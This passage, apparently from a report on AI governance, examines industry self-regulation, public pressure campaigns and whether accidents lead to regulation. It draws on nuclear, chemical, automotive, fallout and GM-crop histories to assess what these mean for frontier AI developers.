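Both industries had a shared reputation to protect. In the chemical industry, polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. This helps to explain why companies set up a common programme, but not why INPO did better. The other conditions probably explain more of that difference. King and Lenox emphasise penalties imposed by "informed outsiders" and borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

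Comparing only INPO and Responsible Care can't prove that the regulator made the difference, because the two programs differed in many ways. But the electric utilities' handling of coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, shows how much the regulator matters. After political opposition blocked rules on the ash, the utilities followed their own voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The same industry that made INPO work was much less careful where no regulator backed its promises.

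### Whether AI companies meet the conditions

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper based on aviation and nuclear power, argues that voluntary safety schemes can be important in AI too, because they use the companies' expertise. Frontier developers meet some of the conditions for a scheme like INPO, but not the most important ones.

A serious AI accident would hurt every developer if it led to a strict law, but it could also help the competitors of the company responsible. A bank that lost confidence in OpenAI could move its work to Anthropic within weeks, whereas a utility doesn't gain customers when a reactor melts down in the next state. If a developer expected an accident at another company to bring in more new business than it cost in extra regulation, it would have little reason to spend money on preventing that accident. Developers' interests are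 closest for disasters so large that customers would turn against AI altogether.

There are even fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. However, King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between the utilities. A utility could lend its best engineers to another without losing business. AI developers compete with each other, and an inspector on loan from a rival might learn how to build a better model.

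The oil spill commission heard similar worries about trade secrets when it considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, also pointed out that his industry kept moving to new places and technology, whereas nuclear plants used a few known designs. AI models change faster than both drilling technology and nuclear plant designs.

New companies can also refuse to join. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. If INPO can't easily recruit newcomers after more than four decades, an AI body would probably struggle to recruit startups and foreign developers unless a law or a major customer required them to join.

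The Frontier Model Forum can't penalize a developer that leaves, and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the White House accord. Insurers could impose one, as they did on nuclear plants, but they would need reliable information about each developer to charge careful ones less than careless ones. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find that many AI labs disclose too little for outsiders to verify their safety claims or establish who is liable for harm.

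Large customers might act sooner. RAND, an American research organisation, has outlined a programme in which the government would authorise developers for federal use, as well as an industry consortium that would certify companies' security. If federal agencies bought only from authorised developers, losing that status would cost a company significant revenue. A developer with few government customers would lose much less.

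*A regulator in reserve.* The European Commission comes closest to the NRC's role, since it can fine a developer and restrict a model's access to the market. The US government's testing centre has no such power. According to ARI, the White House has been holding back models on criteria it hasn't specified. This is a poor substitute. In the model above, a company pays for self-regulation because it lowers the company's risk from 60% to 20%. If the company can't tell what officials object to, it can't expect good conduct to lower the risk, so it will pay nothing.

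A regulator also has to stay strong after the industry starts checking itself. In 1982 the NRC cut one kind of team inspection from 10 the previous year to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' claims of an urgent need for electricity are now pushing nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety principles. If so, the AI industry is helping to weaken the NRC, which backs the INPO scheme that AI companies might want to copy.

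### Self-regulation that prevents a better law

If companies regulate themselves to avoid a law, the public may end up worse off than under the law. Thomas Lyon, an economist who helped develop the threat-of-law model, writes in *Green firms bearing gifts* that a sudden shift to voluntary environmental protection seems strange, "if not downright suspicious".

His own model shows when suspicion is justified. Suppose a law would be worth 30 to a group of campaigners, and they could certainly get it passed at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 20. If companies voluntarily do something worth 21 to them, the law would add only 9, which is less than it would cost to pass, so the campaigners stop. They are 1 better off than with the law, and the companies have avoided it.

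That result depends on the companies keeping their word. If they appear to provide 21 but provide only 5, the campaigners have given up a law worth much more. Outsiders could detect such a shortfall in the chemical industry only because the government made companies report their emissions, whereas nobody outside AI developers can measure their most important safety work.

People who would have benefited from the law without campaigning for it can lose even if the companies are honest, because they get 21 instead of 30. The loss is larger when the public finds it hard to organise. If the campaign would cost 25, companies have to offer only a little more than 5 to stop it, and those people lose nearly 25. This may apply to AI safety, since the people at risk are numerous and scattered, and most know little about the technology.

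But a weak voluntary agreement can be the result of a stronger law's failure rather than its cause. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that a government may turn to agreements that offer companies help and good publicity because political opposition has already ruled out anything tougher. The White House accord could be an example. Trump opposed binding rules before anyone signed it, so refusing to sign would not have produced a federal law in September 2026.

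AI companies also say they want a law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes voluntary commitments and government testing as building blocks for one. This is some evidence against the suspicion that companies make commitments only to avoid legislation. However, OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, so it might still be using a mild rule to avoid stricter ones. Its response when Congress considers a bill stronger than its own proposal will be better evidence.

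A legislature could keep the threat from fading by enacting the law in advance and suspending it for companies that pass independent checks. Suppose the law would again cost a company 100. If neglecting safety raised its chance of failing the checks from 20% to 60%, the company would pay up to 40 to prevent that increase, whether or not AI was in the news that year. This would work only if companies could not choose who checked them.

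## How public pressure has changed technology policy

Companies only need to fear a law if it might pass, and passing one often takes effort from people outside government and company management. Public pressure is action by such people that leaves a government or a company worse off if it keeps things as they are. It differs from public opinion, which is what people tell a pollster. A shop loses no sales if 70% of its customers dislike an ingredient but keep buying the food. If 5% of customers start shopping next door, though, it loses about 5% of its sales and has a reason to change the recipe.

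Public opinion still matters because campaigns need sympathetic people to recruit. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, a study of Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, argues that protests are more likely to influence policymakers when the public already agrees. But polls are poor predictors of what people will do. The study cites a survey in which fewer than 0.5% of Americans named Medicare or Social Security as their top priority, yet a politician who cut either would soon face public opposition.

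### The channels of pressure

| Channel | Whom it reaches first | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Legislators and governments | Years, or less if politicians expect to lose |
| Purchases | Retailers, then their suppliers | Weeks or months |
| Employees | Managers | Days if key people quit; years if recruits stay away |
| Courts | The company or agency that someone sues | Months or years |
| Protest | Journalists, then officials and companies | Coverage within a day; policy much later |
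| Press | Voters, customers and politicians | Hours or days |

Pressure from customers can work quickly because a retailer can change suppliers without waiting for a law. Greenpeace warned food companies that they would lose profits if customers rejected GM ingredients, and Europe's major supermarkets removed those ingredients between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. A government can also apply this pressure as a customer. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reports that the US government's purchasing agency, which bought 60,000 cars a year, ordered 17 safety features for its 1966 models. Carmakers later adopted half a dozen of them.

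Courts can stop a company that doesn't care about its reputation, but only if it has broken a law. In 1998 the Irish group Genetic Concern challenged Monsanto's permission to test GM crops. Monsanto, an American seed company, admitted before the case that losing could lead to similar ones across Europe. Monsanto won, but The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* reports that public support for GM food collapsed across much of the continent.

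Protest can change a company from within. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the movement against biotechnology weakened the executives who championed the technology, divided company leaders and made investments look riskier. Some companies moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. In *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003), Joyce Tait of Edinburgh University suggested that multinational companies would probably not keep their research headquarters in Europe if they saw no market there and their staff faced public hostility.

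Most people learn about these issues from the press. According to *Go mobilize*, press stories that dramatised the risks during the GM campaign made readers more opposed to GM, whereas more coverage by itself probably had little effect.

Proving that pressure changed a policy is hard, because governments rarely act for a single reason. Dates can rule out some claims, since evidence that campaigners published after a decision can't have caused it. Comparing places with and without an effective campaign is better, but often there are no suitable places to compare.

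### Car safety in the United States

For 20 years after the Second World War, the US government tried to reduce road deaths mainly by encouraging states and drivers to do better. President Truman held a national safety conference in 1946, and Safe Driving Days followed under President Eisenhower in 1954 and 1955. Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* attributes these efforts to the beliefs that safety was a matter for the states, that drivers could learn to be careful, and that carmakers should set their own rules. Deaths rose from 33,500 in 1946 towards 50,000 two decades later.

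In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style before safety. Reformers wanted federal safety standards for new cars. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors at first blamed crashes on bad drivers and poor roads, according to *Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety*, by the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Ford's Lee Iacocca told *Time*, "Styling sells cars and safety does not." The evidence of what buyers wanted was less clear, since about one in seven buyers of new Fords ordered seat belts when the company promoted safety in the mid-1950s.

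Nader's book sold modestly at first, as Daugherty notes. Then the public learned that General Motors had sent investigators to look into his private life. The company apologised to Nader and a Senate subcommittee, and the publicity made the book a bestseller. The Senate passed a safety bill that June and the House later approved it unanimously, according to *This Day In History*. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966.

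Congress might well have passed some car safety law without Nader. The death toll was rising, and Johnson had called for action in his State of the Union address in January, before the scandal broke. But the scandal made it much harder for legislators to side with the carmakers. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’* (2021) cites the historian Lizabeth Cohen, who traces a wider wave of consumer activism to Nader's fight with General Motors.

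Carmakers had begun to fit padded dashboards and seat belts as standard before the Act, but The Harvard Crimson's *Hell on Wheels* points out that they did so only after the public started paying attention. Public pressure therefore contributed even to the voluntary improvements.

The number of lives the law saved is less certain. The People's Pharmacy's *Unsafe At Any Speed Book* says the death rate, evidently per 100 million vehicle-miles, fell from 5.30 in 1965 to 1.33 in 2022, a drop of 75%, or about 2.4% a year. But Truman had put the 1941 rate at 12, which means it fell by about 3.3% a year before the Act. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different sources and the easiest improvements may have come first, but it shows that deaths per mile were falling long before federal standards.

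The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, estimated that 3.5 million deaths were avoided between 1966 and 2014, according to Common Dreams (2016). The estimate is based on deaths per mile and appears to count the whole improvement since 1966. Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the safety agency's own research attributes much of that improvement to other factors.

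They also describe how the agency changed after public attention moved on. Until 1974 it mainly wrote standards, some of which forced carmakers to develop new technology. Carmakers fought these in court, and many drivers were furious at attempts to make them wear seat belts. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely turned to recalling defective cars, which has had no demonstrable effect on overall safety. When it returned to writing standards, it mostly required features that carmakers were already adding. Public pressure had helped create the agency, but it didn't protect the agency's most ambitious standards, and some of it was against the seat belt measures.

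### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

Open-air nuclear tests scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. Rain carried it onto pasture, and it passed through cows' milk into children's bones and teeth, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand*. In December 1958, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth so that a laboratory could measure how much strontium-90 they contained.

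The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) puts the number of teeth at more than 250,000. That is a better sign of commitment than a poll answer, since somebody had to save each tooth, fill in a card and send both to the survey. In the wider movement, thousands of scientists signed a petition against testing, and tens of thousands of American women held a one-day strike in November 1961. Some campaigners wanted to end all nuclear tests, but the tooth survey gave them the most direct argument against atmospheric tests. Much of the nuclear weapons establishment opposed them, and scientists who questioned the tests risked their careers as suspected communist sympathisers.

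The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Within four years the average amount of strontium-90 in baby teeth had halved, according to History News Network.

The Appendix claims that the survey "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign. The survey's most famous finding is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey* includes this among the findings that helped convince Kennedy, but that is impossible because children born in 1963 would not have started losing their baby teeth until about 1969.

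Earlier results were available in time. A paper in *Science* in November 1961 showed that levels had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s. In 1963 the survey announced a thirty-fold increase since 1951, according to Missouri Encyclopedia. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Eric Reiss, a doctor at Washington University in St. Louis, then presented the research to the Senate in support of the treaty. The survey is therefore more clearly connected to the Senate's approval of the treaty than to Kennedy's decision to negotiate it. Polls showed a large majority in favour by the time the Senate voted, but Kennedy had campaigned for the treaty after it was agreed, so some of that support came after the agreement.

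The main rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Afterwards Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both had reason to show that they could agree on something. The treaty also served their own interests, since they could keep developing weapons through underground tests while other countries would find it harder to build a bomb. Because atmospheric tests were easy to detect from abroad, banning them also avoided the long dispute over letting in foreign inspectors.

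The crisis probably explains the timing better than the protests do, since people had been protesting about fallout for years. But it doesn't explain why the two governments chose to stop the tests that contaminated milk. Without public pressure, they might still have reached an agreement after the crisis, but perhaps on something else. The history article *Collecting data on a global scale* (2024) concludes only that three programmes for measuring fallout "helped to turn the tide". One was the tooth survey, and the other two belonged to the US Atomic Energy Commission and the United Nations. Some of the evidence against testing therefore came from the commission that ran the American weapons programme.

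The treaty gave parents less reason to worry about milk, but the arms race continued. Underground tests were still allowed if the fallout stayed inside the country that carried them out. Governments did not sign a ban on all tests until about 33 years later, according to The Vintage News' *Baby Tooth Survey* (2022). The St. Louis group had dissolved long before then, soon after its members seemed to have achieved their goal and stopped collecting teeth.

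### Genetically modified crops in Europe

GM foods first reached European shops without an outcry. Two British supermarket chains sold GM tomato purée without incident between 1995 and 1997, according to The Conversation's *GM foods big biotech is quietly winning the war*. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM foods rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

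Mad cow disease was a major reason Europeans distrusted official assurances about GM crops. British officials had said that beef from infected cattle was safe, but in 1996 scientists linked it to a fatal brain disease in people. GM crops began to reach the European market that year, and officials again assured the public that there was nothing to fear. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005) reports that in a 2002 poll, only 14% of Europeans trusted their national authorities to tell the truth about biotechnology, while nearly half trusted consumer organisations and 46% trusted environmental groups.

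Campaigners wanted shops to stop selling GM food and governments to stop approving it. They faced wealthy seed companies (Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998) and the European Commission, which promoted the technology. *Go mobilize* found no protests of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Small groups got attention in other ways, such as protesting naked at a world food summit or occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes.

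Several large retailers, including Sainsbury's in Britain and Carrefour in France, formed a group to buy GM-free ingredients for their own-label products, according to European Sources Online. Some governments also banned crops that the European Union had approved. In 1998 a group led by France vowed to block new approvals until the rules on labelling and safety were stricter. The environment ministers made the halt explicit in June 1999. The halt lasted until May 2004, when the Commission approved the import of a variety of sweetcorn after ministers failed to agree. But in 2005 the ministers voted to keep national bans that the Commission wanted to lift. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

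Campaigns against GM food, unlike those over cars and fallout, can be compared across countries. Schurman and Munro (2009) found in *Targeting capital* that the British campaign effectively closed the market, whereas a similar American one had a negligible effect. Britain would probably not have rejected GM food so quickly without a campaign, but the American result shows that a campaign alone was not enough. Schurman and Munro attribute the difference partly to how the food industry worked in each country. A supermarket that sells food under its own name has more to fear from an unpopular ingredient than a company that sells grain in bulk.

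*Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) notes that other researchers emphasise interest groups, political institutions or culture. These explanations can work together. Mad cow disease made people receptive to the campaign, supermarkets had a commercial reason to give in, and European rules let a few determined governments hold up everyone else.

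### When pressure does not match the risk

The campaign's success is very weak evidence of how dangerous the crops were. Pew describes a general scientific consensus that they posed no food safety or environmental risks. When approvals stopped in 1998, the EU's scientific committee had already given favourable opinions on 13 applications for GM plants. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) rates mad cow disease as having low relevance to the risks of GM crops. The disease was more relevant to whether people should believe officials who said food was safe.

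The rules that followed didn't match the risk either. From 2004, soya oil made from GM soya needed a label even if no test could detect the difference, but cheese and beer made with enzymes from GM microorganisms did not. The Commission said this was consistent with existing law, which did not require labels for enzymes used in processing. American officials pointed out that cheese and beer were major European exports.

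Critics of the halt saw it as a victory for fear over evidence. The Conversation argues that environmental groups needed a new cause after Greenpeace had to apologise for overstating how much oil was left on the Brent Spar storage buoy. The World Trade Organization ruled that the EU had broken its commitments on food safety measures. President George W. Bush blamed European restrictions when African governments refused American food aid during a famine, but European officials strongly denied the charge.

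Supporters replied that nobody knew enough about the environmental effects. The European Environment Agency's *Genetically modified organisms* said that Europe had too little experience of growing the crops to judge, for instance, whether their genes would spread to wild relatives. Campaigners also defended people's right to choose their food. GMWatch's *We won't sell it majority of EU retailers say no to GM* (2005) cited the retailers' policies as proof that food without GM ingredients was practical on a large scale. Many Europeans saw no benefit to themselves from the early crops, which mainly helped farmers and seed companies, so even a small doubt was a good reason to avoid them.

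That argument justifies labels and supermarkets' decisions better than it justifies the halt on approvals. A shopper can refuse GM food for any reason, but a ban also stops people who would have bought it. The environmental argument for waiting was stronger, but it depended on using the time to learn more. Mitchell reports that field trials of GM crops in the EU instead fell by 87% after 1998, so the backlash also reduced the research that could have answered the environmental question.

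### What the successful campaigns shared

Each campaign asked for something specific enough for an official or company to agree to: federal standards for new cars, an end to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, or supermarkets that didn't sell GM food. If the campaigns had only asked for safety to be taken seriously, officials and companies could more easily have responded with speeches instead of action.

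The successful campaigns also had allies inside government. Senator Abraham Ribicoff and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor, argued for car safety, according to National History Day's *Social Effects*. President Kennedy himself wanted a nuclear test ban. Green parties held seats in several European parliaments and cabinets, but in the United States both the Clinton and Bush administrations defended GM crops, which may be another reason the American campaign against them failed.

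Finally, a solution was ready to adopt in each case. The government's list of features for its own cars showed what a safety standard could require. The superpowers could move their nuclear tests underground, and supermarkets could buy ordinary soya.

These three cases are all successes, so they can't show how often campaigns with the same advantages fail. A ready solution can also limit what a campaign achieves. Underground testing made the treaty easier to sign, but it let the superpowers keep developing nuclear weapons.

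## The argument that regulation follows accidents

Europe stopped approving GM crops even though none had been involved in an accident, and the scandal that helped car safety legislation through the US Congress concerned private investigators rather than a crash. Many people nevertheless believe that governments regulate a technology only after it has visibly hurt someone. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that this idea is now commonplace among scholars of regulation.

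### Three claims that sound alike

"Regulation follows accidents" can mean any of three things:

1. Accidents often come before regulation.
2. Regulation rarely comes without an accident.
3. An accident is enough to produce regulation.

Examples of accidents that came before regulation are easy to find. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people. At the time, companies could sell a new drug without government approval, but a 1938 law changed that, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* recounts.

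Lists of such pairs can't show that an accident is enough, although people often use them to argue that it is. Whoever writes the list starts with a law and looks back for its accident, so accidents that led to nothing never get on it. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be crises of that kind. Whether Katrina is one depends on what counts as a result. Congress passed a law in 2006 that reorganised the federal emergency agency, but it's debatable whether that was a significant change in regulation.

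They also give an example of regulation without a crisis, the Acid Rain Program in the 1990 Clean Air Act. California's and New York's frontier AI laws likewise predate the Hugging Face break-in. A few exceptions can't refute the claim that such regulation is rare, though. The bigger problem is that "accident" can be defined so broadly that the claim means little more than that laws follow bad news. The events that Carpenter and Sin list as supposed causes of laws include Ralph Nader's work on cars, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and the birth defects that the drug thalidomide caused over several years.

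### How an accident opens a policy window

The best-known explanation of why accidents matter comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984. Kingdon describes three "streams" of activity that mostly run separately:

- *Problems.* Officials learn about problems from statistics, from reports on existing programmes and from sudden events such as disasters.
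- *Proposals.* Specialists work out policies and argue over them, often long before anyone in power wants them.
- *Politics.* Elections change who governs, interest groups push for what they want, and politicians try to judge the national mood.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a proposal and the politics can come together. Someone who already has a proposal, whom Kingdon's followers call a policy entrepreneur, then presents it as the answer to the problem that has the public's attention. For car safety in 1966, the problem was the rising death toll, the proposal was the government's list of safety features, and the General Motors scandal changed the politics.

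An accident can draw attention to a problem and may change the national mood, but someone still has to write the bill. Attention fades quickly, so anyone who starts drafting after the accident may finish too late. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn (2007) counted 52 mentions of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in congressional hearings during the Congress that was sitting when it happened, and only three in the Congress that began eight years later.

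An opportunity for new policy can arise without an accident. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says that policy entrepreneurs can also get an issue onto the agenda from within the policy process.

### Why some disasters change more than others

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied why some disasters lead to new policies and others don't. He calls a disaster a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues set out his definition in *During Disaster* (2021). The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and must do harm or reveal the possibility of harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time. Covid-19 was not a focusing event by this definition, because it spread over weeks, it affected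 the whole world, and health officials knew about it before most of the public did.

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It uses news coverage and congressional testimony to measure how much attention each disaster got and what people wanted done about it. His lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005) lists five influences on attention: news coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spread, which groups mobilised, and attitudes towards existing policy. If witnesses blame a policy failure, Congress has something to fix, but if they only ask for help with rebuilding, it can send money without changing policy.

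Witnesses at hearings on hurricanes mainly asked for disaster relief, whether or not the hearing was about a specific storm. Witnesses at earthquake hearings also talked mostly about relief when the hearing was about a specific earthquake. At other hearings, they talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, which Congress created in 1977 after scientists and engineers campaigned for it. A similar programme for wind damage did not exist until 2004.

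Birkland attributes much of this to expertise, since the professional community working on earthquakes was much larger. He also notes that hurricane warnings give people time to flee, which makes prevention seem less urgent, and that protection against hurricanes relies on unpopular limits on where people may build, whereas protection against earthquakes relies on engineering. His comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

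The damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill was easy to see, and the outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and an already polarised debate over nuclear power. However, the accident also led the utilities to found INPO, one of its most important consequences, which someone looking only at Congress would miss.

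The people involved also compete over how much will change after a disaster. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that some groups try to widen the debate while others try to contain it.

Attention does not guarantee lasting change. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland argues that it turns into policy only if the news media cover the disaster, a large part of the public cares, organised groups take up the issue, and usable policy ideas already exist. Even a new law may only give more money to existing programmes. Congress passed eleven laws on Covid-19 between March and August 2020, but DeLeo and colleagues found that these dealt with the pandemic's effects rather than preventing the next one. Their study covers only the first months, when Congress had good reason to deal with the emergency first. They also cite research suggesting that policy windows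 usually open after repeated experience of a problem and rarely after a single event.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument that an accident will lead to regulation of the technology involved depends on four premises:

1. People can see the harm.
2. They blame the technology for it.
3. They think rules could have prevented it.
4. A proposal is ready when they start paying attention.

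The need for visible harm helps explain why the *Exxon Valdez* had more effect on Congress than Three Mile Island did. But measurement can reveal harm without an accident, as the survey of baby teeth did for strontium-90. DeLeo and colleagues point out that when case numbers rise fast enough, as in the swine flu pandemic of 2009, governments respond much as they do to a sudden disaster. Visible harm therefore includes harm that people can see only in statistics, which somebody has to collect and publish.

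People can dispute who or what is to blame for an accident. Birkland's lecture lists several explanations of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, including an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers for contaminated food, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor for a crash. If the public accepts such an explanation, the likely result is a punished captain or a cancelled contract rather than a law for the whole industry. People can also blame the wrong technology, as when mad cow disease helped turn Europeans against GM crops, which had nothing to do with it.

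A disaster that nobody could have prevented can still lead to regulation, as long as people believe that rules would reduce the damage. California tightened its building rules after several earthquakes, which nobody can prevent or reliably predict. Birkland even thinks that the lack of warning makes people more willing to prepare. Officials may still resist the idea that rules would help, because they look less guilty if a disaster seems unforeseeable.

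Good evidence supports the need for a ready proposal. According to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 drug law, the agency had been asking for stronger powers since Franklin Roosevelt became president. Congress had held hearings on several bills by 1935, two years before the elixir deaths. But the accident may only have hastened a law that was already under discussion. Congress can also move quickly without a long-prepared plan. Its first Covid-19 spending bill became law on 6 March 2020, two days after it was introduced. But that bill mostly paid existing agencies to do more, which is much easier than working out new duties for an industry.

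Even if each premise is usually true, all four may not usually be true together. Suppose people can see the harm in 65% of accidents, blame the technology in 65% of those, think rules would have helped in 65% of those, and have a proposal ready in 65% of those. Then 0.65⁴, or about 18%, of accidents would meet all four conditions.

### What a list of laws leaves out

Suppose a country has had 100 accidents and passed 20 safety laws. Each accident happened in a different industry and year, and at most one law followed it.

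| | A law followed | No law followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| No accident | 2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 20 | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 20 laws, 18 (90%) followed an accident, but only 18 of the 100 accidents (18%) led to a law. The first figure supports the claim that regulation rarely comes without an accident, and the second contradicts the claim that an accident is enough to bring regulation. Reading "90% of laws followed an accident" as "90% of accidents lead to a law" makes accidents seem five times as likely to lead to a law as they were.

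We can't conclude even from the 90% that accidents cause laws. We also need to know how often laws pass without an accident. If there were 100 cases of an industry going a year without an accident, and two of them produced a law, a law would be nine times as likely after an accident (18% compared with 2%). If there were only 11 such cases, two laws would also be a rate of 18%, and accidents would make no difference.

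A loose definition of "accident" makes coincidences more likely. If alarming events happen at random, then

*chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−events per year × years)*

If an industry has one alarming event every two years on average, and a historian accepts any event in the five years before a law as its cause, about 92% of laws would be attributed to an event even if the events had no effect. Some real lists allow much longer gaps. Birkland's lecture links the 1977 earthquake law to several earthquakes, including one in Alaska 13 years earlier. That link may well be real, since the Alaskan earthquake prompted the first ideas for a national policy, but the dates alone can't establish it.

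*Policy Shock* (2017) contains ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Its editors, Balleisen and colleagues, acknowledge that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed a crisis. That choice suited their question, which was how crises lead to different kinds of regulation, but it means the cases can't show how often a crisis leads to any regulation.

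### Studies that include the failures

A fairer test includes disasters that led to no policy change. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared the number and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries over eight years with changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk. After they allowed for income, earlier policies and the types of disaster, countries with more or worse disasters generally had not improved their policies more than other countries.

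This is strong evidence against the idea that a disaster is enough to bring about regulation. A few countries could still have learned a great deal from disasters without changing the average much. Technological accidents may also have more effect than natural disasters, since there is usually a company to blame.

Kahn studied how members of the US House of Representatives voted after five technological disasters, including Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. An environmental group had picked out 380 important votes, and Kahn connected 15 of them to the disasters. He compared each member's votes on those 15 with that member's votes on other environmental issues in the same year. Members were 5.4 percentage points *less* likely to take the environmental side on votes connected to a disaster.

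Kahn's explanation is that the disasters encouraged bolder proposals. Members who sponsored bills after a disaster had taken the environmental side in about 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn allowed for the sponsor's record, the difference between votes on post-disaster bills and votes on other bills almost disappeared. Environmentalists seem to have asked for more after a disaster, and their colleagues were no more willing than usual to agree.

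Two House votes on liability for nuclear accidents support the same conclusion. In 1975 the House voted on whether to remove a cap on what the nuclear industry would pay after an accident, and in 1987 it voted on whether to raise the cap. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened between the two votes. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched to the industry's side and five switched away from it.

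The environmental group's list may make Congress look less responsive than it was, because the list mostly left out issues on which members agreed. If a disaster leads nearly everyone to support a rule that was disputed before, Kahn's data could omit that shift. The House finally passed its oil spill bill by 375 votes to 5.

### Haste and delay

Even if an accident produces a rule, the rule may be a bad one, because accidents put pressure on politicians to act before anyone has established what went wrong. Balleisen and colleagues describe responses that range from stricter standards to cosmetic measures that hide inaction.

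Birkland gives an example in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new Department of Homeland Security. Yet the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, and the more obvious failures were in intelligence, military planning and immigration controls. The FBI and the CIA had far more power to prevent another attack but stayed outside the new department. FEMA was politically weaker and couldn't resist the move.

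Birkland argues that the new focus on terrorism left the country worse prepared for natural disasters. Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, and the federal response was widely seen as a failure. It is hard to say how much the reorganisation was to blame, because FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks, local officials also made mistakes, and Katrina might have overwhelmed even a better agency.

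Delay is also harmful, because people keep getting hurt and the chance to pass a law may disappear. Suppose a technology causes 10 units of harm a year. A rule passed now would prevent 4 of them each year, while two years of investigation would produce a rule that prevents 7. Over ten years, the quick rule would prevent 40 units and the better rule, which starts in the third year, would prevent 56. If the better rule has less than about a 71% chance of passing after the delay, the quick rule would prevent more harm on average. The chance may be lower than that if attention fades as fast as it did after Three Mile Island.

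A legislature could pass the quick rule and improve it after two years. This would prevent up to 64 units of harm, but only if lawmakers do revise it. Congress did not return some of FEMA's lost functions until 2006, after Katrina. The calculation also assumes that the quick rule does some good, and Birkland disputes that the 2002 reorganisation did any.

*Policy Shock* suggests that governments could reduce the conflict between speed and care by setting up permanent agencies of experts to investigate crises and recommend policies. The agencies would already have staff and procedures when an accident happened, so they could begin at once and might finish while politicians were still paying attention. They would also need access to the evidence, which is often held by the company that had the accident.

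## Accidents and laws from steam boilers to the ozone layer

The United States first had to choose between a quick rule and a better-informed one in the 1830s, when steamboat boilers were exploding and killing passengers and nobody knew why. The explosions went on for decades, and Congress at various times ignored them, paid for research, passed a weak law and passed a strong one, so steamboats are a good first test of the claim that regulation follows accidents. The later cases include a large accident that led to no new safety law, and rules that came before anyone was hurt. Because the cases are hand-picked, we can use them to see what else was in place when a law followed an accident, but not to estimate how often accidents lead to laws.

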